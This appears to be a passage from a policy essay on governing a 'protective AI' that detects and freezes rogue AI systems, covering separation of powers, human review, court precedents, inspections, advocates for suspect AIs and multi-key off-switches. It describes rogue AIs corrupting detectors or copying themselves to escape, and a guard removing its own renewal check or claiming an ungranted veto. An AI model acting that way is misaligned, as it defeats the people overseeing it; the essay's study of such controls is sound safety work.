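Neyman's night-watchman would look for signs of a breach, decide what to do and carry out the decision itself. States combine these powers under Article XII, but a protective AI does not have to. One system can detect breaches, a second body can decide on the response, and a third system can carry it out. The detector would have no means to strike. The deciding body would see the raw evidence as well as the detector's finding, so that it could see any doubts about that finding. The acting system would accept only signed orders that named a target, a measure and an expiry date.

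Separation makes it harder to cause a wrongful strike. If a rogue AI has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of the three parts, it has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all of them. A corrupted detector can raise a false alarm but cannot act on it alone. However, a single corrupted part may be able to block a justified strike, and the chance that at least one part is corrupted is about 27%. The guard therefore needs spare detectors and a way to freeze a suspect before the deciding body meets.

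The three parts must also be separate in practice, because a single company that ran them all could order a strike by itself. Different developers should supply the models, and the people who run the detector should not earn bonuses based on how many rogue AIs it finds.

### What Petrov had time to do

The usual safeguard for a decision like this is to have a human approve it. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received satellite warnings. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov could not order a nuclear response himself, but his report would have gone to people who could. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators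 later found that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov was useful because he had information that the alarm system lacked, and a few minutes to use it. Twenty years later, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Formally, humans made that decision too, but the crew had only about a minute. They accepted the system's classification and fired, killing the two men on board.

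Human approval of a strike on an AI may often be closer to the Patriot case, because a suspect can copy itself in seconds. Reviewers may also get too many alarms to check properly. If a detector monitors 10 million running instances and wrongly flags 1% of them each day, reviewers receive 100,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day, and most of them would soon be clicking "approve" or "dismiss" without reading.

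Human review is most useful when there is time to investigate. A machine can freeze the suspect immediately, and a human can then decide whether to extend the freeze. The reviewer should have evidence from a source other than the detector, as Petrov had radar to check against the satellite warning. Staged false alarms can test whether reviewers ever disagree with the machine. Once the suspect is frozen, deletion can always wait for human approval.

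### Emergency freezes and botnet takedowns

Courts already allow urgent action on one side's evidence. In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other party if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally expires after at most 14 days, with one extension for good cause. The party requesting it usually has to deposit money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. An emergency power for protective AIs could have the same features, but last hours instead of days and exclude irreversible measures.

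Judges have already approved something close to a strike against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the US government replace the command servers of a botnet called Coreflood. The new server sent the malicious program on each infected computer a command to stop running, and repeated it because the program started again after a reboot. The court allowed this without the owners' permission, but the FBI asked the owners it could identify for written consent before removing the program.

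Later operations went further. In 2021 a court in Texas approved a warrant for the FBI to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of email servers without telling the owners first. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure had made it easier for a single judge to authorise searches of damaged computers in many districts. In both cases the government described the permitted commands in advance, which is a good model for orders to an acting system.

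The cases are an imperfect precedent, because the botnets were already committing crimes and nobody thinks a botnet has interests of its own. A court that hears only one side can also make serious mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a court in Nevada to give it control of more than twenty internet domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose service hackers were using. The transfer cut off many legitimate customers, millions by No-IP's account, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. An AI provider accused on similar evidence would want the court to hear from someone who knew how its customers used the system.

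### Inspections and an advocate for the suspect

An inspection can resolve some of the suspicion. The MIRI draft lets a party request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. The accuser and the accused both approve the inspectors, and each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council must agree unanimously before an inspection begins, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

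Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no state has ever requested one, perhaps because governments fear revealing their intelligence or receiving a request in return. An unused right to inspect gives little reassurance, so a protective AI should also carry out random inspections, which don't imply suspicion of anyone.

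For AIs, 24 hours' notice is far too long, since a suspect could delete a copy in a moment. The guard can save the suspect's state first and inspect it afterwards. Inspections do not need an annual limit of 20 either, because software can inspect software with little effort. The AI verifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could help protect the inspected company's trade secrets by reporting a verdict without the underlying code.

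Someone should also argue the suspected AI's side. The American agencies never wrote a paper asking whether Saddam had destroyed his weapons, because no one was assigned to do it. An advocate would look for innocent explanations, such as an assigned security test or a confusing instruction, and could ask investigators to replay the incident under different conditions. Investigators could also question a copy of the frozen AI in isolation, although the copy might lie.

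In some British national security cases, a special advocate sees evidence that the government withholds from the accused, and usually may not discuss it with them afterwards. An advocate for an AI could similarly learn how a detector works without telling the suspect, which might use the information to escape detection next time. The advocate need not believe that AIs have rights, because a mistaken strike would harm the owner, the customers and other AIs. An AI advocate should come from a different developer than the suspect and the detector, for the same reasons that an AI judge should.

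### Stopping the protective AI

A protective AI may itself go wrong, or its controllers may use it against rivals. The simplest protection is an off-switch with several keys. Suppose five people each hold one. If the protective AI is abusing its power, each has an 80% chance of using the key. If it is working properly, each has a 10% chance of falling for a trick and using it anyway. The result depends heavily on how many keys it takes:

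| Keys needed to stop it | Chance that an abusive guard keeps running | Chance that a sound guard is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03% | 41% |
| Two | 0.7% | 8% |
| Three | 6% | 0.9% |
| Four | 26% | 0.05% |
| Five | 67% | 0.001% |

The figures assume that the key holders decide independently. They will not if they all rely on reports from the protective AI, so they should get their information elsewhere. Even if they do, the unanimity rule that Neyman suggests for retiring the watchman is dangerous in this example. The low thresholds are tolerable only if a second protective AI is ready to take over.

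The power to freeze other AIs could also expire every week unless a court or panel renewed it. An abusive guard would then have to win approval again, instead of merely avoiding removal. The acting system could check for a current renewal before obeying an order. A guard that controlled its own servers might remove this check, so the off-switch and the renewal need to work through hardware the guard does not control. Scher and colleagues mention a similar idea for states, in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's chip clusters. Either side could then shut down the other's clusters, which guards against betrayal but adds a new way to start a crisis.

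The people who control a protective AI may order an unjustified strike. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their principals' instructions unless those would breach a chosen treaty. A protective AI built this way would refuse to delete a competitor's model if there were no proof of a breach. This is an attractive limit on governments, but someone has to interpret the treaty in doubtful cases. If the AI always does so itself, it gains a veto that nobody granted it. It could instead treat a doubtful order as a request for a short freeze and refer the question to a court.

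Finally, reviewers should examine every strike afterwards, including those that turned out well, and every suspicion the guard did not act on. A reviewer who sees only complaints will mostly learn about mistakes that had powerful victims. The guard's operator could pay into a compensation fund in advance, modelled on the escrow in Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, so that the owner of a wrongly frozen AI need not sue a government to recover the loss.

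### Which existing bodies could do this

The Security Council can lawfully authorise force against almost any threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. Buchanan and Keohane point out that no court can review the Council's actions. The Council might eventually approve strikes on a rogue AI that all five permanent members feared equally, but it could not supervise daily freezes.

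Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission would therefore be a plausible body to authorise long suspensions of commercial models in Europe.

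Its powers apply to companies, though, and depend on their compliance. If an escaped AI has no provider, there is nobody to receive the order. The act also excludes military and national security uses, and it largely leaves out unreleased models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model, so a regulator whose authority began at release would have acted too late.

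Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that Washington had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments could use the channel to warn each other that an AI had escaped, or to explain that a freeze on a Chinese server was not the start of an attack. The channel has no authority to approve a strike, but it could help the governments agree on facts before acting, as a call to Washington would have helped Petrov's superiors.

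National courts are closest to having what an authorising body needs. They can issue urgent orders, hear both sides later, award compensation and review what the police did, and they have already authorised remote commands to computers without the owners' knowledge. Judges would need technical staff and a rota that covered nights and weekends, since a freeze that lasts only hours could expire before a hearing on Monday. A court's authority generally ends at the border, so a protective AI that found a suspect on a foreign server would have to ask that country's courts or the server's operator to act, unless the two governments had agreed in advance to honour each other's temporary freezes.
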